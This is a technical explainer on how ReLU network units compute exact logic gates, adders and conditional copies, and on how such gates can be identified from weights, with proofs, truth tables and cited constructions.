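# Logic Gates and Bit Manipulation in ReLU Networks: How to Build Them and How to Recognise Them in Weights

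## What a ReLU unit computes when its inputs are bits

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU unit, is a small component of an artificial neural network. It multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number, adds up the results together with a constant, and outputs the total if the total is positive and zero otherwise. Most networks apply such units to quantities that vary continuously, like the brightness of a pixel. When the inputs are only ever 0 or 1, a unit with suitable numbers behaves as a logic gate, the element from which engineers build digital circuits. Take a unit with two inputs, x and y, that computes ReLU(x + y − 1):

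| x | y | x + y − 1 | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unit computes the logical operation AND, since its output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. When only one input is 1, the total is 0. When both inputs are 0, the total is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, builds adders and a simulated computer out of this unit and a few others like it.

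The numbers that multiply the inputs are the unit's weights (here 1 and 1), and the constant is its bias (here −1). Strictly, ReLU is only the function applied at the end, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A layer is a set of units that take the same inputs, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. Networks often end in a readout, a weighted sum of unit outputs plus a constant. A readout can be negative, unlike a unit's output, because no ReLU is applied to it.

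A bit is either 0 (false) or 1 (true). A Boolean function takes n bits and returns one bit. Its truth table has 2ⁿ rows, each giving the output for one combination of inputs. Each output can be 0 or 1, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different functions, which is 16 for two bits, 256 for three and 65,536 for four.

*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) defines a literal as a variable or its negation. The negation of a bit y is 1 − y, a weighted sum plus a constant, so a unit can take a negated input with only a change to its weights and bias. Replacing y with 1 − y in the AND unit changes the total to x + (1 − y) − 1, which simplifies to x − y. The resulting unit, ReLU(x − y), outputs 1 when x is 1 and y is 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. In a unit that computes an AND of literals, a negative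 weight marks an input that must be 0 for the unit to output 1.

### Threshold units and ReLU units

Treating a neuron as a logical element goes back to McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, that it fires when a fixed number of its excitatory connections are active within a short window, and that a single active inhibitory connection prevents it from firing. They drew small nets of these neurons for OR, AND, "x and not y" and delaying a signal, and showed how to combine them into larger nets "to order".

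In a McCulloch-Pitts net without loops, every neuron stays silent if every input is silent. McCulloch and Pitts proved that such nets can realise a logical expression only if it is false when all its parts are false. This rules out plain negation, because NOT x must be true when x is off. A ReLU unit can compute NOT because a positive bias lets it be active when its inputs are all 0. For example, ReLU(1 − x) outputs 1 when x is 0 and 0 when x is 1. Inhibition in their nets also differs from a negative weight, but McCulloch and Pitts proved that, apart from timing, nets can do the same things with a milder form, in which each active inhibitory connection raises the neuron's threshold by one. This has the same effect as a weight of −1.

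The 1943 neuron differs from a ReLU unit in its output. A threshold unit like the 1943 neuron outputs only 0 or 1, so it discards how far its total went past the threshold. A ReLU unit outputs that distance. With weights 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1, a threshold unit computes OR, with outputs 0, 1, 1, 1 down the truth table. A ReLU unit with the same weights and zero bias, ReLU(x + y), outputs 0, 1, 1, 2, which is the number of inputs equal to 1. *Limits on representing Boolean functions by linear combinations of simple functions* (2018), a paper in complexity theory, notes that on Boolean inputs a ReLU gate's output is guaranteed only to be non-negative and need not be a bit.

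Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that no choice of weights makes a single ReLU unit compute OR exactly. The proof takes three lines. Let u and v be the weights and b the bias.

- With both inputs off, the output must be 0, so b cannot be positive.
- With one input on, the output must be 1, so u + b = 1 and v + b = 1.
- With both on, the total is u + v + b, which by the previous line equals 2 − b. Since b is zero or negative, the output is at least 2, and OR requires 1.

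A ReLU unit's output keeps rising once its total has passed zero. This doesn't matter for AND, because only one row of its truth table gives a total above zero. OR needs a second unit to cancel the excess. The difference ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x + y − 1) does this, with values 0, 1, 1 and 2 − 1 = 1. More generally, Krishnan and Mossel (2026) observe in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* that for any whole number z, ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 1 when z is zero or more and 0 when z is negative. Two ReLU units and a subtraction can therefore reproduce any threshold unit with integer weights and an integer threshold.

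Converting a ReLU network into a threshold network can take many more units than the reverse. *Expressiveness of Rectifier Networks* (2015) gives a general method for converting a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a true-or-false output. The method needs a threshold unit for every subset of the original units, so ten ReLU units become 1,024 threshold units in the first layer alone. Not every network needs so many, but the paper also shows that some ReLU networks express Boolean functions that correspond to much larger threshold networks.

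The graded output is a nuisance for OR but useful for other purposes, especially arithmetic. The unit ReLU(x + 2y) outputs 0, 1, 2 or 3, a different number for each of the four input combinations. It packs two bits into one integer, which later units can unpack, rather than computing a Boolean function, whereas a threshold unit can pass on only one bit, whatever its weights.

### What makes a gate exact

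An exact gate is a unit, or a small group of units, that outputs exactly 0 or 1, as its truth table says, on every combination of 0/1 inputs. The demand is strict, and it excludes many units that someone might loosely describe as detecting a condition. Compare three units that all respond most strongly when x and y are both on:

| x | y | ReLU(x + y − 1) | ReLU(x + y − 0.5) | ReLU(2x + 2y − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
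| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The unit ReLU(x + y − 0.5) outputs 1.5 when both inputs are on, 0.5 when only one is on, and 0 when neither is. A researcher who sorted inputs by how strongly they activate the unit would find "both on" at the top and might well label the unit "x and y", but that label ignores the 0.5 output. If the next layer adds the outputs of three such units, each with one input on, it gets 1.5, the same as from one unit with both inputs on. Any analysis of later layers that relies on the label will be wrong in such cases.

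ReLU(2x + 2y − 2) outputs 0 in the three rows where AND does, but outputs 2 where AND outputs 1. For any positive number c, ReLU(c·z) equals c·ReLU(z), so halving the unit's weights and bias makes it an exact AND gate, and doubling its outgoing weights keeps the network's behaviour unchanged. Rescaling cannot fix ReLU(x + y − 0.5), because no positive factor turns its output of 0.5 into the 0 that AND requires.

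The definition refers to a "small group of units" because a gate's output may come from several units together. In the two-unit OR above, one unit counts the inputs and the other computes AND, so neither outputs OR by itself. Ghoukasian and Kratsios's method produces networks with a certificate of what each such group computes, and they expressly do not claim a meaning for every single unit. They also restrict the certificate to inputs of 0 and 1. A ReLU unit also returns a number for an input of 0.3, but the definition of an exact gate doesn't cover such inputs.

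The truth table also does not determine how a network computes its answer. The readout ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − y) gives 0, 0, 0 and 1 down the table, so it computes AND, but neither of its units computes AND by itself. One copies x, and the other computes "x and not y". The single unit ReLU(x + y − 1) gives the same outputs on bits, so the two networks cannot be told apart from their truth tables.

### Why anyone reads gates out of weights

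Identifying a unit as an exact gate completely describes what it does on its permitted inputs. We rarely know this much about part of a neural network, and it comes close to the goal of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how networks compute their outputs. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes that goal as specifying a network's computation completely, potentially in a form as explicit as pseudocode.

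A network built from exact gates can be checked one gate at a time. With 64 input bits, a network has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Testing a sample can miss whatever matters. The puzzle network in Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* outputs 0 for almost every input, so a solver learns almost nothing by just running it. But if a network with 64 input bits consists of a thousand exact two-input gates, checking it means verifying 4,000 truth-table rows, four per gate, plus the wiring. These checks are enough because the network's inputs are bits, so the first layer outputs bits, the second layer therefore receives bits, and so on to the last layer. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, use the same principle in the opposite direction. They start from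 a circuit, replace each gate with a small ReLU network, and prove that the resulting network reproduces the circuit exactly on a digital computer and that its graph has roughly the same shape as the circuit.

Such a check establishes what the network computes, but not whether that is what it was meant to compute. Ghoukasian and Kratsios note that their networks match their circuits perfectly, but that a circuit inferred from limited data can still be wrong.

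### Hand-built weights and trained weights

Everything so far has assumed that somebody chose each weight for a known purpose, either by hand or with a compiler, a program that turns a description of a computation into weights that carry it out. Bates's package is a compiler that takes a description of a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and produces a network that simulates it. For a machine that checks whether brackets in a string match up, with six internal states and five symbols, the compiler creates 30 AND units, one for each pairing of a state with a symbol. At each step exactly one of them outputs 1, and its outgoing weights determine what the machine does next.

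Training, by contrast, starts from more or less arbitrary weights, and an algorithm adjusts them in many small steps so that the network makes fewer errors on examples. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* compares this with ordinary software, where a programmer writes source code and a compiler turns it into a binary file. Training goes straight from an objective to the parameters, with nothing like source code in between. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah likens reading a network to reverse engineering a compiled binary. The comparison is nearly literal for hand-built weights, but for trained weights it assumes that there is a tidy program to recover.

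Bates argues that the readability of compiled networks does not carry over to trained ones, whose units may be permuted, rescaled and entangled. H units can be ordered in H! ways (3,628,800 for ten units), which Bates considers a fundamental limit on reading networks after training. The permutations seem to me the smallest part of the difficulty.

Reordering the units doesn't change the weights of any unit, so a reader who examines units one at a time never has to search through the possible orders. The halving and doubling described above deals with rescaling, which leaves entanglement as the serious obstacle.

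Suppose a trained unit has weights of 1 on x and y, a bias of −1, and a weight of 0.05 on each of 98 other inputs. It computes x AND y when the other inputs are all off. If 20 of them are on, they add 1 to the total, and the unit outputs 1 when x is on and y is off, even though the small weights look like noise. Whether the unit behaves like AND therefore depends on which inputs tend to occur together, which can't be read from the weights. In a compiled network the other 98 weights would be zero, so checking the four combinations of x and y would be enough to tell whether the unit computes AND.

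Even small changes to a compiled network's weights can break its gates. Ghoukasian and Kratsios warn that further training may not preserve their certificate. In the AND unit, moving the bias from −1 to −0.9 changes the outputs from 0, 0, 0 and 1 to 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1.

Researchers use compiled networks to prepare for studying trained ones. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind language models, so that researchers could try their interpretability tools on models they already understood. However, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled transformers contain only the components their program needs, and that an attempt to translate them into transformers with realistic-looking weights produced models whose individual layers were largely unfaithful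 to the original program. Compiled weights are therefore an easier test of a tool than trained weights.

A reader of hand-built weights can assume that gates are present, list each unit's nonzero weights, write out the truth table and follow the connections. In a trained network, the presence of a gate is a hypothesis, and testing it requires measuring the unit on chosen inputs, knowing which inputs actually occur, and altering the unit to see what changes downstream.

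## Building AND, OR, NOT and XOR from weights and biases

The AND unit ReLU(x + y − 1) and the unit ReLU(x − y) follow the same rule. A unit that should output 1 only when p particular inputs are all 1 and certain other inputs are all 0 has a weight of +1 on each input that must be 1, −1 on each input that must be 0, and 0 on the rest. Its bias is 1 − p, however many inputs must be 0.

When the inputs match the target combination, the p inputs that should be 1 add up to p, and the bias of 1 − p brings the total to 1. Each wrong input lowers the total by 1, whether it is a 0 that should be 1 or a 1 that should be 0, so ReLU returns 0 if any input is wrong. The bias doesn't depend on the number of negated inputs, because a negated input with the right value is 0 and adds nothing. For example, the unit that detects a, b and c on with d and e off has p = 3 and computes ReLU(a + b + c − d − e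 − 2).

A function of this kind is a conjunction, the AND of a set of literals. Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove the rule for plain inputs, and substituting 1 − y for an input y extends it to negated ones. Four familiar gates drop out:

| Gate | Must be 1 | Must be 0 | Bias, 1 − p | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT x | none | x | 1 | ReLU(1 − x) |
| x AND y | x, y | none | −1 | ReLU(x + y − 1) |
| x NOR y | none | x, y | 1 | ReLU(1 − x − y) |
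| x and not y | x | y | 0 | ReLU(x − y) |

NOR is "neither x nor y", the negation of OR. The truth tables are:

| x | y | NOT x | x AND y | x NOR y | x and not y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Why a single unit computes nothing else

Conversely, if a single ReLU unit outputs only 0 or 1 on all 0/1 inputs, and is not constantly 0, then it computes a conjunction of literals. This converse is more useful than the rule itself for reading weights.

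To prove it, write the unit's total as L(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. L must equal 1 wherever the output is 1, and it can never exceed 1, because the output would then exceed 1 too. So 1 is the largest value L takes on any combination of bits, and the unit outputs 1 exactly where L reaches it.

To maximise a linear function of n bits, each bit can be chosen separately. A bit with a positive weight must be 1, a bit with a negative weight must be 0, and a bit with zero weight can be either. These conditions form a conjunction of literals. Geometrically, the 2ⁿ combinations of bits are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and the maximum lies on a face, meaning the corners left after fixing some bits and letting the others vary. A face can be a single corner, an edge, a square and so on up to the whole cube, which corresponds to the constant 1, the conjunction of no literals.

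The same argument pins down the weights:

- The maximum of L is the bias plus the sum of the positive weights, and it equals 1. The bias is therefore 1 minus the sum of the positive weights.
- Start from a combination where L is 1 and change one bit that has a nonzero weight w. L falls by |w|, and it has to fall to 0 or below, so |w| is at least 1.
- An input that the function does not depend on has a weight of exactly 0.

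These conditions are also sufficient, so a unit can be checked from its n weights and bias without computing all 2ⁿ rows of its truth table. For example, ReLU(3x − 1.5y − 2) is an exact gate because both weights have size at least 1 and the bias is 1 minus the positive weight, 3. The signs of the weights identify it as "x and not y". Its totals before the ReLU confirm this, since they are −2, −3.5, 1 and −0.5 for (x, y) = (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). On bits, it computes the same function as ReLU(x − y), even though the weights differ.

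Only 3ⁿ + 1 gates on n inputs are exact. They are the constant 0 and the 3ⁿ conjunctions in which each input appears plain, negated or not at all.

| Inputs | All Boolean functions | One threshold unit | One ReLU unit, exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 28 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 82 |

The threshold column has no known formula for general n, which *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (2026) calls surprising for so basic a quantity. The paper measures a neuron's capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions it can compute. With four inputs, a threshold unit has a capacity of 10.9 bits and an exact ReLU gate has 6.4 bits.

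A ReLU unit can separate inputs as well as a threshold unit can. Its output is positive exactly when its total is positive, so applying a threshold afterwards would recover all 1,882 functions. The count falls to 82 because an exact gate must output 1 on every input it accepts. For example, the majority function of three bits is 1 when at least two of them are 1. ReLU(x + y + z − 1) is positive in the right four rows, but it outputs 1 in three of them and 2 in the fourth, where all three bits are 1.

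The six two-input functions that cannot be built this way are OR, NAND (the negation of AND), XOR (exactly one input is 1), XNOR (the negation of XOR) and the two implications. A conjunction of k literals on n bits is 1 in 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ rows of its truth table, which is always a power of two. This rules out OR, NAND and the implications, which are each 1 in three rows. XOR and XNOR are each 1 in two rows, but those rows are opposite corners of the input square, while the two rows where a conjunction is 1 share an edge.

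Kratsios and colleagues list implication among the gates that one ReLU layer computes, but the unit they give, ReLU(1 − a − b), computes NOR. "a implies b" is false only when a is 1 and b is 0, so its truth table has three 1s and no single unit can compute it on its own. A correct version is 1 − ReLU(a − b), which negates "a and not b" in the readout.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios show without geometry that a single ReLU unit cannot compute XOR, using the same argument as for OR. If a unit outputs 0 when all inputs are off and 1 when any one input is on alone, it must output at least 2 when two inputs are on together, but OR requires 1 and XOR requires 0. The argument uses only two inputs, so it also rules out OR and XOR of more than two inputs.

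Bates gives the standard explanation for why a single unit cannot compute XOR, which is that XOR is not linearly separable, meaning that no straight line has (0,1) and (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. This is correct, and it also explains why a threshold unit fails. It does not explain why a single ReLU unit cannot compute OR exactly, because OR is linearly separable.

### Repairing OR and XOR

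From here on, let s be the sum of the inputs. OR should be 0 when s is 0 and 1 for every larger s. The two-unit difference that fixed two-input OR, ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), works for any number of inputs. Another construction, 1 − ReLU(1 − s), needs only one unit. That unit computes the NOR of all the inputs, and the readout subtracts its output from 1 to get OR.

The two versions of OR look different in a weight matrix. The version that subtracts one unit from another has two units with positive weights and biases of 0 and −1, and their readout weights have opposite signs. The version built through NOR has one unit whose weights are all negative, and its readout includes a constant of 1.

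XOR also has two common forms. One adds two conjunctions, ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x). The first unit computes "x and not y" and the second computes "y and not x". They are never both 1, so their sum is always 0 or 1. The other form is s − 2ReLU(s − 1), where s = x + y. The second term subtracts 2 when both inputs are 1, so the output is 0, 1 and 0 for s = 0, 1 and 2.

The counting form extends to parity, the XOR of many bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. For r bits, Ghoukasian and Kratsios use r units with alternating coefficients:

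ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2) − 2ReLU(s − 3) + …, ending at ReLU(s − r + 1).

The first term makes the sum climb by 1 for each additional input. Once s passes 1, the second term changes that slope from +1 to −1, the third changes it back to +1 once s passes 2, and so on. The result is a zigzag that returns to 0 at every even number. With four bits:

| s | ReLU(s) | −2ReLU(s − 1) | +2ReLU(s − 2) | −2ReLU(s − 3) | Total |
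|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −6 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

All r units have the same weights and differ only in their biases, which are 0, −1, −2 and so on. This makes the pattern easy to spot in weights set by hand.

A deeper network needs far fewer units. Ghoukasian and Kratsios use Telgarsky's triangle map, ReLU(2ReLU(t) − 4ReLU(t − ½)), which rises from 0 to 1 as t goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as t goes to 1. The network divides s by a power of two at least as large as r, then applies the map repeatedly. Each application folds the range of possible counts in half and keeps odd counts odd. If five of eight bits are on, the values are 5/8, 3/4, 1/2 and 1, and the final 1 means the count is odd. For 64 bits, this takes six applications of three units each, or 18 units in twelve layers,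 compared with 64 units in one hidden layer. The deeper network is harder to recognise from its weights, because the intermediate units carry fractions and most of them have no truth table to identify.

### Why published costs for the same gate disagree

Sources give different sizes for the same gate, mostly because they count the readout differently. Kratsios and colleagues list OR at depth 1 in their summary table but depth 2 in the lemma behind it. The lemma's formula is ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − s)), where the outer ReLU has no effect when the inputs are bits. The depth is 2 if the outer ReLU counts as a layer, and 1 if 1 − ReLU(1 − s) is treated as one unit followed by a readout that isn't counted.

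The constructions above need the following numbers of units under three conventions:

| Gate | Readout takes inputs and units | Readout takes units only | Output must itself be a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| XOR | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Parity of r bits | r − 1 | r | r + 1 |

XOR needs one unit if the readout can take s directly from the inputs. Otherwise, it needs a second unit to pass s to the readout as ReLU(s).

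A readout of a single ReLU unit cannot compute XOR exactly. Such a readout has the form c + a·ReLU(L), and to be exact it must take only the values 0 and 1. If ReLU(L) is 0 for some input, then it is either a rescaled exact gate or constantly 0. If ReLU(L) is never 0, then L itself takes at most two values across the binary inputs, which happens only when it depends on at most one bit. In both cases the readout computes a conjunction, the negation of one, or a constant. There are 2·3ⁿ − 2n such functions, or 14, 48 and 154 for two, three and four inputs. For two inputs, this leaves out only XOR and XNOR.

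Inside a larger network, a readout usually needs no extra layer because the next layer begins with a weighted sum and can absorb the coefficients, as Ghoukasian and Kratsios point out. For example, to compute (x OR y) AND z, let u be the NOR unit ReLU(1 − x − y), so that x OR y is 1 − u. Substituting this into the AND unit gives ReLU((1 − u) + z − 1), which simplifies to ReLU(z − u). The network has two units in two layers, and neither computes OR. Someone applying the conjunction rule to the second unit would find "z and not u", which is equivalent to (x OR y) AND z once u has been identified as NOR.

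### From any truth table to a network

The conjunction rule is enough to turn any truth table into weights. For each row whose output is 1, add a unit that detects that row, with a weight of +1 where the row has a 1, a weight of −1 where it has a 0, and a bias of 1 minus the number of 1s in the row. Then add the units up. The input always matches exactly one row of the table, so at most one unit outputs 1 and the sum is the required bit. For the majority of three bits the rows are 110, 101, 011 and 111, and the network is

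For bits x, y and z, the majority function is ReLU(x + y − z − 1) + ReLU(x − y + z − 1) + ReLU(−x + y + z − 1) + ReLU(x + y + z − 2), which equals 1 when at least two of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise.

The outputs need not be bits. If a row should give 7.3, its unit gets a readout weight of 7.3. Mukherjee and Basu (2017), in *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates*, state that one hidden layer of at most 2ⁿ units, one per corner of the cube, followed by a weighted sum, can represent any real-valued function of n bits. They write their bits as −1 and +1, which changes the weights but not the number of units. They also prove that the result does not extend to real-valued inputs, because no single hidden layer, however large, can then compute the maximum of 0, x and y, although on 0/1 inputs that maximum is OR.

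The truth-table method works for any Boolean function, but it rarely gives a good design. Majority of three bits takes four units this way, but ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2), where s is the sum of the bits, computes it with two. For the parity of ten bits, the method uses 512 units, while the alternating sum uses ten. Mukherjee and Basu's second bound relies on this saving. Every function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities of subsets of the bits, and a parity of k bits takes k units, so a function made of a few small parities needs only a small network. Kratsios and colleagues start from general circuits instead of truth tables and show that about 5·2ⁿ nonzero parameters, which is still exponential in n, suffice for any Boolean function of n bits when n is large.

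Fewer, shorter conjunctions can describe the same table, but their sum can exceed 1 if more than one is true at once. For example, majority can also be written as "x and y, or x and z, or y and z", and when all three bits are on, the conjunctions sum to 3. Bates handles the general case with three layers. The first computes the conjunctions, the second computes their NOR, and the third negates the result. When no two conjunctions can be true together, as in the transition table of Bates's simulated Turing machine, a plain sum replaces the NOR and the negation, leaving two layers.

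### The half adder, built twice

A half adder adds two bits, a and b. The result is 0, 1 or 2, so it takes two binary digits, a sum bit (a XOR b) and a carry bit (a AND b). Bates's version uses three layers of two units each. Each layer overwrites two positions in a vector of bits and leaves the rest unchanged.

The first layer computes AND in one position, as ReLU(a + b − 1), and NOR in the other, as ReLU(1 − a − b). The second layer negates each position with a unit of the form ReLU(1 − v), which turns AND into NAND and NOR into OR. The third layer computes the sum bit as ReLU(NAND + OR − 1), because exactly one input is on when at least one is on but not both. It also recovers the carry by negating NAND.

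| a | b | Layer 1: AND, NOR | Layer 2: NAND, OR | Layer 3: sum, carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Each of the six units exactly computes a named logic gate. Bates's full adder combines two of these half adders with an OR of their carries, and it also accepts a carry from the previous digit.

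One hidden layer is enough to add two bits, a and b. Let u = ReLU(s) and v = ReLU(s − 1), where s = a + b. The carry is v, and the sum bit is u − 2v.

| s | u | v | Sum bit, u − 2v | Carry, v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This is the earlier XOR construction, with its AND unit also providing the carry. It uses two units, compared with six in Bates's construction. Neither unit computes XOR, and u is not a gate, because it outputs 2 when both bits are on.

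Bates needs the sum bit as the output of a unit, because the next module takes it from a fixed position in the vector. A second layer with ReLU(u − 2v) and ReLU(v) would be enough, for a total of two layers and four units. But a value of 2 could then pass between the layers, and Bates designs these gates so that every intermediate value is a bit when the inputs are bits. This makes the network larger, but a reader can check each unit against its own truth table, whereas in the compact version u and v have to be read together.

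## Copying a value, and copying it only on a condition

Most of the values that pass through Bates's half adder must come out unchanged. Copying them takes extra units in a plain layered network, because each layer receives only the outputs of the previous layer. For example, if a network computes (x XOR y) AND z, with the XOR in its first layer and the AND in its second, the first layer also needs a unit that outputs z so that the second layer can use it.

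A bit z is never negative, so ReLU(z) = z, and one unit with a weight of 1 and a bias of 0 copies it. That unit would turn a negative value into 0, so copying a value x of either sign takes two units, combined as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). If x is 5, the units output 5 and 0, and if x is −5, they output 0 and 5, so the difference is always x. *Designing Universal Causal Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives the same pair as input weights of 1 and −1 followed by output weights of 1 and −1. Both units' outputs are non-negative, so each needs only one unit in every further layer, and the last layer can subtract one from the other. If x has a known lower limit −B, a single unit is enough, because ReLU(x + B) = x + B and the next layer can subtract B through its biases.

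The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) lists exact copying among four basic operations for combining ReLU networks. Copying matters most where paths of different lengths meet. If one input of an adder has passed through two layers and the other through five, the shorter path needs three layers of copying. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) calls this depth synchronization.

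### Gates inside an identity matrix

An identity matrix has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so multiplying a vector by it returns the same vector. To build a gate, Bates starts from an identity matrix and changes only the rows that the gate needs. This layer takes four bits and stores the AND of the first and third in the first position:

| Unit | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
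| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | x₁ AND x₃ |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x₂ |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | x₃ |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | x₄ |

The layer overwrites x₁. If a later layer needs the old x₁, an earlier one has to copy it to a spare position first.

Most rows in such networks only copy a value. The adders in Bates's bracket-checking network work on a vector of 66 numbers, so each half-adder layer has two rows that compute something and 64 identity rows. The layer with the 30 AND units also has 59 identity rows. Anyone reading the weights can ignore the identity rows at first.

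In *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers*, Liang, Sha and colleagues (2024) describe every weight matrix of a simulated computer as an identity matrix with one small block replaced. The block's side grows only with the logarithm of the vector's length. But they store bits as −1 and +1, and an identity row followed by ReLU turns −1 into 0, so copying these bits requires the two-unit copy or a shift.

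Transformers and many other networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A layer that outputs 0 therefore copies its input unchanged, but overwriting a value requires subtracting the old one. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), which sets a transformer's weights by hand so that it runs programs, erases a value v by adding −ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v), which equals −v. This is the same pair of ReLUs that copies a value in a network without residual connections, with the signs of the outgoing weights reversed.

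### A copy with a switch

Let v be a value between 0 and M, and let c be a control bit. A conditional copy passes v on when c is 1 and outputs 0 when c is 0. One unit does this:

ReLU(v − M(1 − c))

When c is 1, the subtracted term vanishes and the output is v. When c is 0, the total is v − M, which is never positive, so the output is 0. Multiplied out, the unit has a weight of 1 on v, a weight of M on c and a bias of −M. With M = 255, the largest 8-bit number, it behaves as follows:

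| v | c | v − 255(1 − c) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 | 0 | −55 | 0 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 300 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

The value 300 exceeds M by 45, and that excess passes through in the last row. The fault appears only when the switch is off, so a test that always leaves the switch on will miss it.

With M = 1 and a bit for v, the unit becomes ReLU(v + c − 1), the AND gate. A larger M also gives an exact AND as long as v is a bit, because weights of 1 and M with a bias of −M meet the conditions for an exact gate. You therefore can't tell from the weights of ReLU(v + 255c − 255) whether it computes the AND of two bits or copies a byte only when c = 1, unless you also know which values v takes.

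For a signed v between −M and M, the switch needs two units:

ReLU(v − M(1 − c)) − ReLU(−v − M(1 − c))

*Statistical Gains from Looped Estimation under Parameter Budgets* (2026) uses this form to compile a program with several phases into a single residual ReLU block. Each phase has its own control bit, and the instructions of inactive phases add 0.

### Why the bound is necessary

No fixed ReLU network, however large, can switch a value of unlimited size. The proof uses the fact that ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so |ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)| is at most |a − b|. In the proof, v stays fixed while c changes from 0 to 1.

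- The total of each first-layer unit changes by its weight on c, whatever v is, so its output changes by at most the size of that weight.
- The total of a second-layer unit changes by at most the sum of those changes, each multiplied by the size of the connecting weight. Its output changes by no more than that.
- The same step applies to every later layer, so the network's output changes by at most some number L, which depends only on the weights.

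A conditional copy has to change its output from 0 to v. It therefore fails for every v larger than L.

L is the sum, over all paths from c to the output, of the product of the sizes of the weights along each path. For the single unit above, L is M, so no network with the same L can switch a wider range. By the same proof, a network that switches byte values must have an L of at least 255, but someone reading its weights may not find one that large, since weights of 16 in two successive layers multiply to 256.

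It is safer to set the switch's M just above the largest v that can occur. Kratsios and colleagues use M in their constructions for the largest value in a computer's number format. Setting the switch's M that high would cover every possible v, but rounding can erase v when it is added to a much larger number. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers near 10⁹ are 64 apart, so adding 5 to 10⁹ gives 10⁹ again. If the computer adds v and M before subtracting M, a conditional copy with M = 10⁹ turns 5 into 0 even when the switch is on.

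The proof doesn't cover units that multiply by a gate, which many language models use, because the product c·v is v when c is 1 and 0 when c is 0, however large v is.

### Choosing between two values

Adding a second conditional copy with the opposite control gives "v if c, otherwise u":

ReLU(v − M(1 − c)) + ReLU(u − Mc)

With M = 255, v = 200 and u = 30, the output is 200 + 0 when c is 1 and 0 + 30 when c is 0. A leak is harder to notice here than in a single switch. For example, if u is 300 and c is 1, the output is 200 + 45 = 245, which looks like an ordinary byte. If v and u are both constants, the choice needs no ReLU units, because u + (v − u)c is a multiple of c plus a constant.

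The bound can limit a whole algorithm. In *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2024) use this selection in every algorithm they build, with duplicate terms for negative values. They note that any value above their bound, Ω, breaks the simulation. Their breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node, assigns priority numbers that grow as it visits more nodes. These numbers pass through selections, so the search is guaranteed to work only on graphs of up to about Ω nodes.

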